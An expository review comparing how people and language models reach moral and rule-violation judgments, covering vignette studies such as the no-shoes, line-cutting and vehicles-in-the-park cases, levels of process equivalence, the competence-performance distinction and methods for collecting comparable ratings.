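# Comparing the cognitive processes behind moral judgment in humans and language models

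## What it would mean for a person and a model to judge in the same way

Moral psychologists study how people decide that an act was wrong, or that someone broke a rule. They usually do this with vignettes, which are short written cases followed by a question. In recent years researchers have given the same vignettes to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models' answers are often close to people's. Similar answers do not establish the process behind them, meaning the sequence of steps by which a person or a model gets from a described case to a judgment.

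A rule against shoes makes a convenient example. The owner of a flat forbids them indoors so that the floor stays clean. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe four visitors to such a flat:

| Visitor | Breaks the wording of the rule? | Defeats its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in with dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Walks in barefoot, with clean feet | No | No |
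| Walks in with brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Walks in barefoot, with filthy feet | No | Yes |

The rule's text is its literal wording, which covers only shoes. Its purpose is to keep the floor clean. A rule-violation judgment is an answer to whether a visitor broke the rule, and people's judgments depend on both text and purpose.

Suppose a person and a model agree that a visitor in dirty boots broke a no-shoes rule and that a visitor with clean bare feet did not. We learn almost nothing from this about how they reached those answers, because a judge could give both by looking only for shoes, looking only for dirt, or weighing the two together. New shoes and filthy bare feet are more informative cases, because a judge who looks only for shoes and one who looks only for dirt would disagree about them. Even if the person and the model agree on all four cases, they may still judge differently,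 since either could have read the published study and remembered how its participants answered.

### Kinds of moral judgment

Whether the visitor broke the rule is also a different question from whether the visitor did anything wrong. Psychologists have used the term "moral judgment" loosely. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists studies that applied it to judgments of how bad an act was, whether it was forbidden, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved. He sorts these judgments into four classes, but grants that some of the classes' features are still speculative.

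| Class | What it is typically about | Main information it draws on | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (good, bad) | Anything | Behaviour and outcome | 300–600 ms |
| Norm judgment (permissible, forbidden) | An intentional act not yet performed | The act | Unknown |
| Wrongness judgment | An intentional act already performed | The act and the agent's mental states | 800 ms |
| Blame judgment | A person's act, or an accident and its outcome | Outcome, causality, intention, reasons, whether the person could have prevented it | 1,600 ms |

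A rule against wearing boots indoors can illustrate the four classes of moral judgment. Mud on the floor is bad even if the dog brought it in. Wearing boots indoors is forbidden even before anyone has done it. A visitor who keeps her boots on out of spite does wrong, while one who runs in to put out a fire probably does not, though both break the rule as worded. Blame can also apply to a visitor who never noticed the sign by the door but should have. Judging that someone violated a rule doesn't fit neatly into any of the four classes. Like a judgment of wrongness, it concerns a finished act, but it depends on a single stated rule that may have little moral weight.

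In experiments, people's answers do differ between the classes of judgment, at least sometimes. Malle and his co-workers gave people a trolley dilemma, in which switching a runaway train to another track saves several people and lets one die. One group was asked beforehand whether switching was permissible, and 65% said yes. A second group was told that the protagonist had made the switch, and 49% called it wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", only about 35% should have done so. The first group explained their answers mostly by consequences, while the second referred more to norms and mental states. In another study, people judged a theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected how bad they thought the theft was, but not how wrong they thought it was.

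Other studies have not found this separation. O'Hara and colleagues got very similar ratings whether they asked if violations were wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and a later study found no differences in mean ratings among five such wordings. Malle suspects that the method produced these results. The studies asked about acts already performed and used graded scales for every question, which may lead people to take "permissible" to mean "not wrong". He acknowledges that nobody has run the full comparison that would settle the question.

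The dispute hardly needs settling before we compare people with models. In the trolley result, answers to one question differed by 14 percentage points from what answers to another question predicted, even though all the respondents were human. A researcher who asked people about permissibility and a model about wrongness could easily report that gap as a difference between people and machines.

### How a model produces a rating

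A person reads the vignette and then ticks a number. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) outlines how a language model produces its number. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the many layers of a transformer network. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's list using the tokens around it, so "bank" gets a different list near "river" than near "loan". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

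A model might be asked to rate the statement that the visitor in new shoes broke the rule, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It might put a probability of 0.1 on "5", 0.6 on "6" and 0.3 on "7" (invented figures). The software then draws one token at random, with roughly those probabilities. If the same question is asked in a hundred fresh conversations, about sixty of the answers will be 6, and the average will be near 6.2. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token.

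In that procedure the rating comes from a single pass through the network. Nunes and colleagues held models to one-token answers in several of their experiments, and point out that such a model processes its input for the same length of time whether it is told to hurry or to reflect. So-called reasoning models write intermediate text first, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) report in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that theoretical work has shown that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass, and that intermediate tokens expand the range of problems it can solve. "The process" in a model can therefore mean the computation inside one pass, or a chain of passes with writing in between. A thought such as "the owner only cares about the floor" might appear in the writing, exist only as a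 pattern of activity in the network, or be absent from both.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across billions of words and adjust the network when it predicts badly. The text includes people arguing about rules, and probably many of the vignettes that psychologists use, since their exact wording is often on the open web. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually have human raters rank its answers so that it learns to produce the kind they prefer.

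It is unclear whether this later training brings a model closer to ordinary human judgment. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, expected it, if anything, to make models more human-like, because the feedback comes from humans. Lin stresses that raters reward answers for being accurate, helpful or engaging, and that developers aim to surpass the average person. Lin's point seems stronger where people are predictably inconsistent, since a rater may well prefer a more consistent answer than he would have given himself. Neither stage, in its standard form, prescribes how the model reaches an answer, because the training scores only the text the model produces.

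### Grains of sameness

Whether two processes are "the same" depends on the level at which we compare them. The usual terms come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it follows and the hardware that carries out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates these levels with sorting. The task is to put a list in order. Bubble sort, merge sort and quick sort are different procedures for doing this, and a laptop or a person rearranging index cards can carry them out. Two systems can therefore produce the same sorted list by different procedures, or follow the same procedure on different hardware.

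For moral judgment, it helps to distinguish more finely between four levels of similarity. At the coarsest level, the same features matter to both judges, so both ratings go up if the visitor's feet are dirty. The person and the model may also form the same intermediate judgments, for instance that the visitor has defeated the point of the rule. They may go further and follow the same steps, combining those judgments in the same order and by the same method. At the finest level, both would use the same physical mechanism, which is plainly false for a person and a model.

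Three imaginary judges show how agreement at one level of detail can hide a difference at the next. Anna asks whether the visitor broke the rule's wording (*t* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the visitor defeated its purpose (*p* = 1 or 0). She considers both together and gives a rating of 1 + 4*t* + 2*p*, which is 7 for dirty boots, 5 for new shoes, 3 for filthy feet and 1 for clean feet. Ben has a list of past incidents with their ratings. He looks at the visitor's feet, finds the nearest match and copies its rating. On these four cases his ratings are identical to Anna's and respond to the same features. But Ben never forms a judgment about purpose, so his ratings can differ from Anna's on a new case. When a visitor with clean bare feet wheels a muddy bicycle across the floor, Anna answers 3 and Ben answers 1.

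Clara is harder to distinguish from Anna. She first checks the wording and settles on 5 or 1, then considers the purpose and adds 2 if the visitor has defeated it. She forms both of Anna's intermediate judgments and agrees with her about every possible visitor, so their final ratings cannot distinguish them. Interrupting them halfway would, because Clara would give dirty boots and new shoes the same 5, while Anna would have no rating yet.

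*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes names for some of these grades. Two systems are "weakly" equivalent if they compute the same function, as Anna and Clara do. They have "hard" equivalence if they match in both algorithm and underlying architecture, which a transformer and a brain do not. "Strong" equivalence lies between the two and comes in degrees, depending on how many of seven features of their processes the systems share. Strong equivalence is the one worth debating for moral judgment, because brains and chips clearly differ and matching answers alone are too easy to achieve.

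Inferring a finer match from a coarser one is a common mistake, which Lin calls the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. Linguists disagree about the same kind of inference. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to commentators who insist that a model's human-like handling of sentences supports no conclusion about the algorithm behind it. One commentary challenges the expectation that models' mechanisms correspond to ours by comparing models to the boxes of an alien civilisation. The reply accepts the comparison, and the dispute that remains is over how far two very different systems that learn to handle the same language should be expected to converge.

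Almeida and colleagues found the problem in their data on models that are now several generations old. In one of their vignettes, a motion detector goes off if more than one person is in a room. Suzy and Billy both walk in, although their boss had told Billy to stay away. People call Billy more of a cause of the alarm than they do when he had permission to be there. If one person is enough to set off the detector, people instead call Billy *less* of a cause when he disobeys. The psychologists who designed the case explain both results by supposing that people imagine Billy obeying. In the original version the alarm would then have stayed silent, and in the altered version Suzy would have set it off anyway.

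GPT-4 was the only model whose average ratings correlated significantly with people's (*r* = 0.68), but it rated the disobedient Billy as more of a cause in both versions. It therefore did not show the reversal that the psychologists had designed the case to reveal. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 had no significant correlation with people overall, but their ratings leaned in the human direction in both versions, though the reversal by itself was small enough to be chance.

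*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that in artificial neural networks, the line between a procedure and the hardware that runs it blurs. The processing in a network that rates the shoe cases may not divide cleanly into steps such as "check the wording" and "check the purpose". Some advocates of such networks as models of the mind suspect that the same is true of much human behaviour. If they are right, there may sometimes be no definite answer to whether a person and a model follow the same steps, because neither process divides cleanly into steps.

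### Competence, performance and the facsimile problem

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms so that they apply to machines without presupposing human knowledge. Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may fail.

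In 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, applied the distinction to morality in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They call one obstacle to telling the two apart the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the difficulty of determining whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. In the shoe example, this is the difficulty of telling Anna from Ben when Ben's list of incidents covers most of the internet.

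The case for caution is that the same score is weaker evidence when it comes from a model. When a person gets all four visitors right, we credit her with a grasp of rules, because we already know a good deal about how people work and can be fairly sure she hasn't memorised the study. We lack that background knowledge about models. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that no model can have encountered before, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want to vary the details of questions, both morally relevant and irrelevant ones. For example, a competent judge should usually find lying to one's spouse more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but should not judge the lie differently because it is told on a Monday rather than a Tuesday.

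Early results with current models are mixed. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which models had to defend their moral arguments against questions about particular steps. Their defences held up, which would be unexpected if the models were only imitating the surface of an argument. This counts against the strongest version of the facsimile worry, at least for that set of cases. But Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models dilemmas set in simulated workplaces, such as whether to intervene in a chemical leak against instructions, and found that rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant shifted how often a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. The dilemmas were built to have two defensible answers, and models might well be steadier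 on plainer cases. Still, a model whose choice changes with the wording is responding to something other than the considerations it cites.

A model can be competent without working as people do. Millière and Rathkopf call the inference that it must work the same way mechanistic chauvinism. On their account, competence depends on generality. For example, a model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at adding even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that stored a giant table of sums would not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. Similarly, a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the format a psychological test requires, but assigns its probabilities in a way that shows the ability.

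Human likeness and competence are therefore separate, and Nunes and colleagues hold that alignment with human answers is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier evaluations for concentrating on whether models predict the right verdict, at the expense of the reasoning, and this focus can mislead. For example, a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems, including their mistakes, would be an excellent model of people but a poor calculator. Mistakes are also valuable evidence when comparing processes, because two judges who make the same odd mistakes are more likely to share a method than two who are merely both right.

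One could object that there is no yardstick other than human cognition, because it is the only uncontested example of thinking in language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from the human case, but they want it to serve as a template for the search, without presuming that whatever doesn't fit is fake. They also cite work on small transformers trained to add with numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Those networks learned a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with it, and the memorised answers dropped away only later in training. This suggests that "facsimile or real" may be too simple a choice. A language model could likewise answer the published shoe vignettes partly from memory and partly by a method that would carry over to the muddy bicycle.

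## What people's ratings reveal about how they judge wrongs and broken rules

To test whether a model judges as people do, a researcher needs a claim about people that the model could fail to fit. The claim that people take the circumstances into account is too loose, because it fits any judge whose answers vary from case to case. Psychologists make more precise claims by collecting subjective ratings, which are numbers that respondents give for how a case seems to them, such as how much worse off an act would leave other people. If people judge an act by this effect, their ratings should predict their verdicts. Even among people who have read the same story, those who give higher ratings should judge the act more strictly.

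### Cutting in line

Queues suit this kind of study because everyone knows the rule and nearly everyone allows exceptions to it. For *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined standing in line at a deli (12 stories), for a single bathroom (7 stories) or at airport security (6 stories). In every story someone wants to go to the front, and the participant answered yes or no when asked if that was acceptable.

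The stories differed in how long the cutter would hold up the line, how much he stood to gain, whether the people waiting would benefit, and how often such a thing happens. For each story, participants also rated the effect on the cutter, on the first, middle and last person in line, and on everyone in line combined, using a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They used the same scale to rate how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line. Finally, they rated how likely the situation was on a given day, from 0 to 100. The paper also mentions an estimate of the delay, but the published list of questions has no such item, so the ratings of the effect on the people in line have to be used instead.

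The table gives the approximate share of people who found cutting acceptable in ten of the 25 stories.

| Who wants to go first | Wants what the line is for? | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Deli: a diabetic who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Deli: a customer who dropped his soup spoon | No | 85% |
| Deli: a customer who wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| Deli: a customer with questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
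| Deli: a customer who wants another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Deli: a customer who wants a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Bathroom: someone about to throw up | Yes | 86% |
| Bathroom: someone who only needs to wash their hands | No | 46% |
| Airport: a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Airport: a traveller whose flight leaves in 3 hours | Yes | 19% |

The rule "no cutting" does not fit these answers. A better rule would be that you may go to the front if you don't want what the line is for, which covers the spoon and the sandwich. But people thought the diabetic could cut and the catering customer could not, and this rule predicts the opposite in both cases.

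Awad and colleagues also argue that any simple rule would produce all-or-nothing results, whereas the share of participants giving each answer in their data is graded. This argument seems weaker. Each participant could only answer yes or no, so a share of 56% might come from people who follow different simple rules, or who disagree about what the deli line is for. The stories that go against the rule are better evidence. We could still keep the rule by adding exceptions for emergencies, repairs and so on, but then we would want to know how people come up with them.

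Awad and colleagues propose that people combine three kinds of thinking. Rule-based thinking applies a familiar rule and ignores the details of the case. Outcome-based thinking estimates who would gain, who would lose and by how much, and it explains why we may shove a stranger out of the path of a train. Agreement-based thinking asks what the people concerned would accept. For example, it may be fine to take some coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she would consent because she will probably run out herself one day. Awad and colleagues classify rule-based thinking as fast and automatic, and the other two kinds as slower thinking that works out when a rule should be overridden. In an early version of the paper, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not yet establish that agreement-based thinking is slow.

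They measured a kind of agreement-based thinking called universalization, which means imagining that everyone felt free to do the same thing and allowing the act only if that world would go well. One sandwich order placed out of turn delays the others by a few minutes. But if everyone who wanted a sandwich went straight to the front, there would be no line. Dropped spoons are rare and quick to replace, so the deli can let everyone who drops one go first.

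Levine and several co-workers had already tested universalization by itself in 2020, with a story about a fisherman on a lake who wants to use a new, more powerful hook. Nothing bad happens if a few people use such hooks, but if many do, the fish die out. People found it less acceptable for him to use the hook when many others also wanted to, even though only he would actually use it. Judging by outcomes alone would not produce this difference, because his action has the same consequences in both versions.

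In the line-cutting data, people were less likely to accept cutting when they rated it as worse for those waiting. The universalization rating correlated most strongly with the verdict. The cutter's own benefit made no consistent difference among people who had read the same story, and the paper concludes that participants thought only of the cost to others. That can't be quite right, because the two airport travellers would delay the line equally, yet three times as many people would let the late one through, so his need must count somehow. Perhaps readers agree so closely about how much he stands to gain that their ratings vary too little to predict the verdict. Or his need may enter through universalization, since a line still works if everyone with an imminent flight goes first.

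Awad and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a procedure in which a story's features lead to the ratings and the ratings lead to the verdict. In the simplest version, each rating counts as one vote. To predict whether a participant would let the man with the dropped spoon go first, the program takes her rating for the last person in line, finds people who gave that story a similar rating, and records the verdict most of them reached as one vote. It does the same with her other ratings, except the one for the cutter's benefit, and predicts the verdict with more votes. It breaks ties with the more common verdict for that location.

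This procedure correctly predicted 79% of the verdicts that the researchers had held back for testing. Going by the shares in the paper, always answering "acceptable" would be right about 58% of the time, and giving each story's majority answer would be right about 72% of the time. The ratings therefore add perhaps seven percentage points of accuracy over knowing only the story. XGBoost, a general-purpose prediction program that contains no theory of morality, also reached 79%. So the data support the claim that these ratings help predict the verdict, but they don't favour voting over other ways of combining the ratings.

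The paper also interprets the airport ratings as a trace of rule-based thinking. People were stricter there than at the deli or the bathroom, although their ratings for the line as a whole and for universalization did not detectably differ between locations, so people may apply the rule at an airport without weighing anything. However, each location had its own stories, and the airport travellers may just have had worse excuses.

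### The wording of a rule and the reason for it

The example of the four visitors to the flat with a no-shoes rule comes from a line of research that began with a dispute in legal philosophy. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that the wording settles ordinary cases, such as a car. Fuller replied that nobody can apply such a rule without considering its purpose, and asked whether it would forbid mounting a wartime truck on a pedestal as a memorial. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) treated the two positions as predictions about what people would say.

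In one study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant that bans dogs so that customers can eat in peace. When a customer brought a badly behaved dog, 96% said the customer broke the rule, compared with 90% for a quiet dog, 48% for a guide dog, 27% for a robot dog and 7% for a goldfish. The volunteers also rated whether each animal or object was a dog, looked like one, behaved like one, and bothered the other customers. Their judgments that the rule was broken were best predicted by their ratings of whether it was a dog and whether it bothered customers, and were not predicted by whether it looked like a dog.

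The guide dog doesn't fit this explanation well. On average, people rated it at least as much of a dog as the quiet dog (6.5 against 6.1 out of 7) and about as bothersome (2.5 against 2.6). If only the rule's text and purpose mattered, the two dogs should have received similar verdicts, but the shares differ by 42 percentage points. Presumably people thought the guide dog's owner had done nothing wrong, which neither rating measures.

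A second study, with four rules and 200 volunteers, found that a rule's text mattered more than its purpose when people judged whether the rule had been broken. The estimated probability that people would see a violation was 93% when an act went against both text and purpose, 62% for text only, 22% for purpose only, and 4% for neither. *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) found almost the same pattern (95%, 65%, 26% and 4%) when 119 people each judged 96 short cases.

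Engelmann and colleagues also recorded how long people took to answer. The median time was about 2.3 seconds when text and purpose agreed, 3.0 seconds when an act broke only the text, and 2.7 seconds when it defeated only the purpose. The researchers analysed these times with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two thresholds, here "yes" and "no". They estimated that evidence for a violation built up about four times as fast when an act went against both text and purpose as when it went against the text alone. People also started slightly closer to judging an act a violation than to judging it compliant. This tendency remained when the researchers asked another 124 people whether the person had *complied* with the rule, so it was not just a habit of saying yes.

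The delay suggests that people weigh both considerations and that the two conflict. Ben, the imaginary judge who copies the rating of the most similar past incident, would have no obvious reason to slow down when someone walks in wearing brand-new shoes.

#### Purpose or moral appraisal?

How people use a rule's purpose is less clear than these results suggest. Nearly all the rules in the early studies had decent purposes, so defeating the purpose also meant doing something mildly bad. People might have been deferring to what the rule-maker wanted or just reacting to the bad behaviour. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, separated these explanations by inventing rules with evil purposes.

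The researchers gave 127 law students in Ireland four rules, each with a decent and an evil version, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a person had violated the rule. One rule restricts a power plant's control room to trained personnel. In the decent version, the rule is meant to prevent accidents. In the evil version, it is meant to hide inhumane research on radiation, and a human rights activist completes the training and walks in. She follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. If people defer to the rule-maker, they should say that she broke the rule.

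| What the person does | Average rating, decent purpose | Average rating, evil purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goes against neither text nor purpose | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Goes against the text only | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Goes against the purpose only | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Goes against both | 6.3 | 4.8 |

Defeating a decent purpose raised the ratings by about two points. Defeating an evil one raised them by about a third of a point, which could be chance. The students also rated how far each person had done "a bad thing", and once the researchers took these ratings into account, the difference between decent and evil purposes disappeared. The students seem to have been responding mostly to whether the act was morally bad, rather than to what the rule-maker intended. A model could fail to reproduce this result if it inferred the rule-maker's purpose and applied it faithfully. It would agree with people about the no-shoes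 rule but, unlike them, would judge that the activist had broken the rule.

Blaming someone can make people more likely to judge that they broke a rule, even when the blame has nothing to do with the rule. In a second study, Flanagan and colleagues gave 168 students only rules with good purposes and varied whether the person was blameworthy for some other reason. For example, one customer who brings a dog into a restaurant treats it well, while another carries it around in an uncomfortable carrier just after an operation. For people who broke only the text of a rule, the average violation rating rose from 2.6 to 4.4 when they were also blameworthy. For people who defeated only the rule's purpose, it rose from 3.1 to 3.5, which could be due to chance.

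The way the researchers asked may explain some of this. A participant who dislikes how the customer treats the dog, but has only one question to answer, may say "violated the rule" to mean "deserves punishment". In a third study, 213 online participants therefore answered separate sets of questions about the violation and about blame. Blameworthiness still had an overall effect, but it was much smaller. For acts that violated only the text of the rule, the average rating rose from 4.1 to 4.7. Students and online workers may differ in other ways, so we can't say exactly how much of the earlier effect arose because participants had no separate question about blame.

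Flanagan and colleagues found that people's judgments of rule violations depended heavily on whether the person could have guessed the rule's purpose, with no detectable difference based on whether the person actually knew it. They told 404 participants either that the person knew the purpose or that the person did not, and varied how easy the purpose was to guess. For example, a no-shoes rule might exist to keep the floor clean, which is easy to guess, or to reduce noise, which is harder. When the purpose was obscure, participants rated breaking the rule's wording as more of a violation than defeating its purpose (about 3.3 against 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4). When the purpose was obvious, they rated defeating the purpose as more of a violation than breaking the wording (about 2.8 against 2.6).

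The paper's interpretation is that people apply a standard of what the person ought to have known. This is plausible and resembles how people assign blame for accidents. But people may also have considered the obscure purposes less important. For example, a ban on phones in class could be meant to make pupils pay attention or to reduce envy over accessories, and few readers will care equally about both.

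These results leave open whether moral appraisal is part of the ordinary concept of breaking a rule. Struchiner and colleagues describe two accounts, both of which fit the existing data. The concept may include both the rule's wording and its moral purpose, or it may include only the wording, and people may misapply it because they don't want to condemn someone who did nothing wrong. A model that follows the text more strictly than people do lacks part of the concept on the first account, but avoids a human mistake on the second.

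### Perceived harm

All these experiments concern particular rules, but the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that acts in general seem wrong to the extent that people perceive harm in them. In their theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a template in which one party intentionally damages another who is vulnerable, and the better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. On this view, two people can disagree about whether an act is wrong because they disagree about whether anyone suffers. For example, someone who condemns burning a flag may see the nation or its soldiers as the victims.

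The theory predicts that the more harmful people think an act is, the more wrong they will rate it. This should hold for every kind of wrong, including disloyalty, disrespect and acts that people find disgusting or impure.

Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists who think morality involves several separate concerns have responded with cases that seem to contain no harm. In 1993 Haidt and two colleagues described a family who eat their dog after a car has killed it, and a woman who cuts up an old flag to clean her bathroom. People's moral judgments followed their emotional reactions to these acts more closely than their beliefs about harm. Haidt later wrote about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception. People who called this wrong often mentioned dangers that the story had ruled out, and many didn't change their minds when the interviewer pointed this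 out. Haidt concluded that an immediate feeling produces the verdict, and that people think of the harm afterwards to defend it.

Gray and Schein reply that readers may not believe a story's claim that nobody gets hurt. Other researchers later found that many readers of the sibling story did doubt its assurances. Gray and Schein also point out that people who have to answer quickly see more victims in supposedly victimless acts, which is hard to explain if people invent the victims after careful thought.

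Some critics worry that the concept of "harm" has become too broad. If it includes damage to a person's soul or to the social order, then calling an act harmful may mean little more than calling it wrong, and ratings of harm and wrongness would almost certainly agree. The lake story raises a different problem. A lone fisherman with a better hook harms nobody, yet people object more when others would like to do the same. A defender could answer that people perceive a potential harm, but this broadens the concept again.

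Gray and Schein believe that seeing harm makes an act seem wrong, and that thinking an act wrong makes people look for a victim. Their theory therefore predicts a strong correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness, but the correlation cannot show which judgment came first for any particular act.

### When the verdict comes first

The same uncertainty affects nearly every rating in this field. A person may notice the harm or the intention and then reach a verdict, or may reach a verdict first and then rate the harm or the intention to suit it. We therefore can't assume that the ratings measure inputs to the verdict, as we would like to.

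In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published the best-known demonstration that people's evaluation of an outcome affects whether they call it intentional. In his story, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Most people (82%) said he harmed it intentionally. Other people read the same story with the word "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally. The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions, so the difference in answers must come from how people evaluate what happened.

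The social psychologist Mark Alicke found something similar when people judge causes. In his scenario, a driver called John is speeding home when he has an accident to which other things, such as oil on the road, also contribute. He is speeding to hide an anniversary present for his parents in one version and a vial of cocaine in the other. People were more likely to name John as the main cause if he was hiding cocaine. Alicke proposes that people first react to the person and the outcome, then interpret the evidence about causation, intention and foresight in a way that supports blaming him. Flanagan and colleagues cite a later study in which people attributed more intention to someone of bad character than to someone of good character, though both caused the harm by accident.

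Knobe does not see a bias here. He has argued that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally, much as they may be part of the concept of breaking a rule. Whether or not he is right, an intention rating already contains some of the moral evaluation it is supposed to explain. The same could be true of ratings of a whistleblower's motives. Asking people whether the moral evaluation came first is not much help, because people are unreliable about the reasons for their own judgments.

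Experiments offer better evidence about the direction, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Awad and colleagues asked half their participants for the ratings first and half for the verdicts first. The order made no significant difference to the verdicts in any of the 25 stories, and they suggest that people had already done the evaluation mentally before giving a verdict. But there were only a few dozen people for each story and order, so even fairly large differences could go undetected. For instance, 84% would let someone in to clean the bathroom in one order and 71% in the other, and this difference was not significant. The comparison also looked only at verdicts, so it could not detect people adjusting their ratings to fit their verdicts.

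Struchiner and colleagues found that asking people one question can change their answers to another. They gave 364 people cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict. They asked everyone whether the person broke the rule, and asked some of them whether the person was also morally to blame. Without the question about blame, acts that violated only the text and acts that violated only the purpose received the same average violation rating, about 3.5 out of 7. With it, the rating for acts that violated only the text rose to 4.6, while the rating for acts that violated only the purpose did not change. The researchers think that people who have already given their view on blame take the question about the rule to be about its wording. The effect means that two answers from the same person on the same page are not independent measurements, but it is little evidence about whether people normally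 judge blame before they decide whether a rule was broken.

One remedy is to put each question to different people. In another study, Struchiner and colleagues wrote 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a message to his phone although the law forbids texting at the wheel. Each of 175 volunteers answered only one kind of question: whether the person had broken the rule, whether the act fell under the rule's wording, or whether the person was to blame. Nobody could therefore adjust one kind of answer to fit another. Across the cases, average violation ratings still correlated with average ratings of both the wording (*r* = 0.55) and blame (*r* = 0.61). However, someone rating blame could have first decided that the driver broke the law and then blamed him for that.

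Researchers learn more by changing a feature of the case and seeing whether the verdict changes. When Flanagan and colleagues gave a rule an evil purpose, the verdicts changed, and because the researchers chose the purpose, the verdicts could not have affected it. This doesn't establish that the evil purpose changed the verdicts by making people disapprove. The law students gave all their verdicts before rating, at the end of the experiment, whether each person had done a bad thing. A student might have seen nothing bad in what the activist did because he had already decided that she complied with the rule. The third study put the questions about violation and blame in random order, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

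The case of the mistreated dog is harder to explain this way. How a customer treats her dog has no bearing on whether she has brought a dog into the restaurant, and little on whether it will bother anyone. If her cruelty makes people more inclined to say she broke the rule, the most natural explanation is that their disapproval of her affects their verdict. This is good evidence that moral appraisal can come before the judgment about the rule, although the effect was small once people could express their disapproval separately.

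## Collecting ratings from people and models that can be compared

Researchers who put such questions to a language model must make choices that hardly arise with people, such as which version to use and how random its answers should be. A poor choice can create a difference between people and models, or hide one. Nunes and colleagues deliberately varied several of these choices in their experiments. In the first, Study 1A, 115 people each rated 16 short cases on a scale from 1 to 7. The cases covered four rules, including the no-shoes rule, and some respondents got newly written versions. Four models rated the same cases in 240 runs each, with each run a new conversation that contained nothing from earlier ones.

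### Setting up the model

A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, and companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites tests in which GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023. If a researcher collects verdicts before an update and ratings of harm after it, the two may fail to match simply because the model changed. Lin recommends recording the date and exact version, and using the API, because chat websites rarely let users choose a version and may carry over memories from earlier chats.

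Nunes and colleagues used dated model versions, but companies had retired some of them by the time of the follow-up, Study 1B. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading a model and keeping it. For Study 1B, Nunes and colleagues chose smaller, cheaper models, which courts are more likely to use in large numbers, so the results don't describe each company's best model.

The next choice is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the question. Almeida and colleagues told models to return only a number and not to explain their reasoning. This makes the answers easy to process and resembles ticking a box, but it also prevents the model from writing out any steps before it answers. A shorter prompt, such as "You are a participant in a study about rule violation", leaves the model freer, but its answers then come in many formats. Lin (2025) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs*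 that researchers who give detailed instructions may end up measuring how well a model follows them. Some researchers also add the profile of a simulated respondent, as in one study of whistleblowing. To find out whether the prompt matters, researchers have to try several and see if the ratings change.

### One case or many

In Study 1A, each person and each model run rated all 16 cases. With every new question, the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own answers, so it can compare cases as people can. But an early answer can make later ones more like it, and Lin warns that the resulting consistency may come from the conversation rather than from a stable way of judging. Using a new conversation for each case prevents this, but then people and models no longer do the same task.

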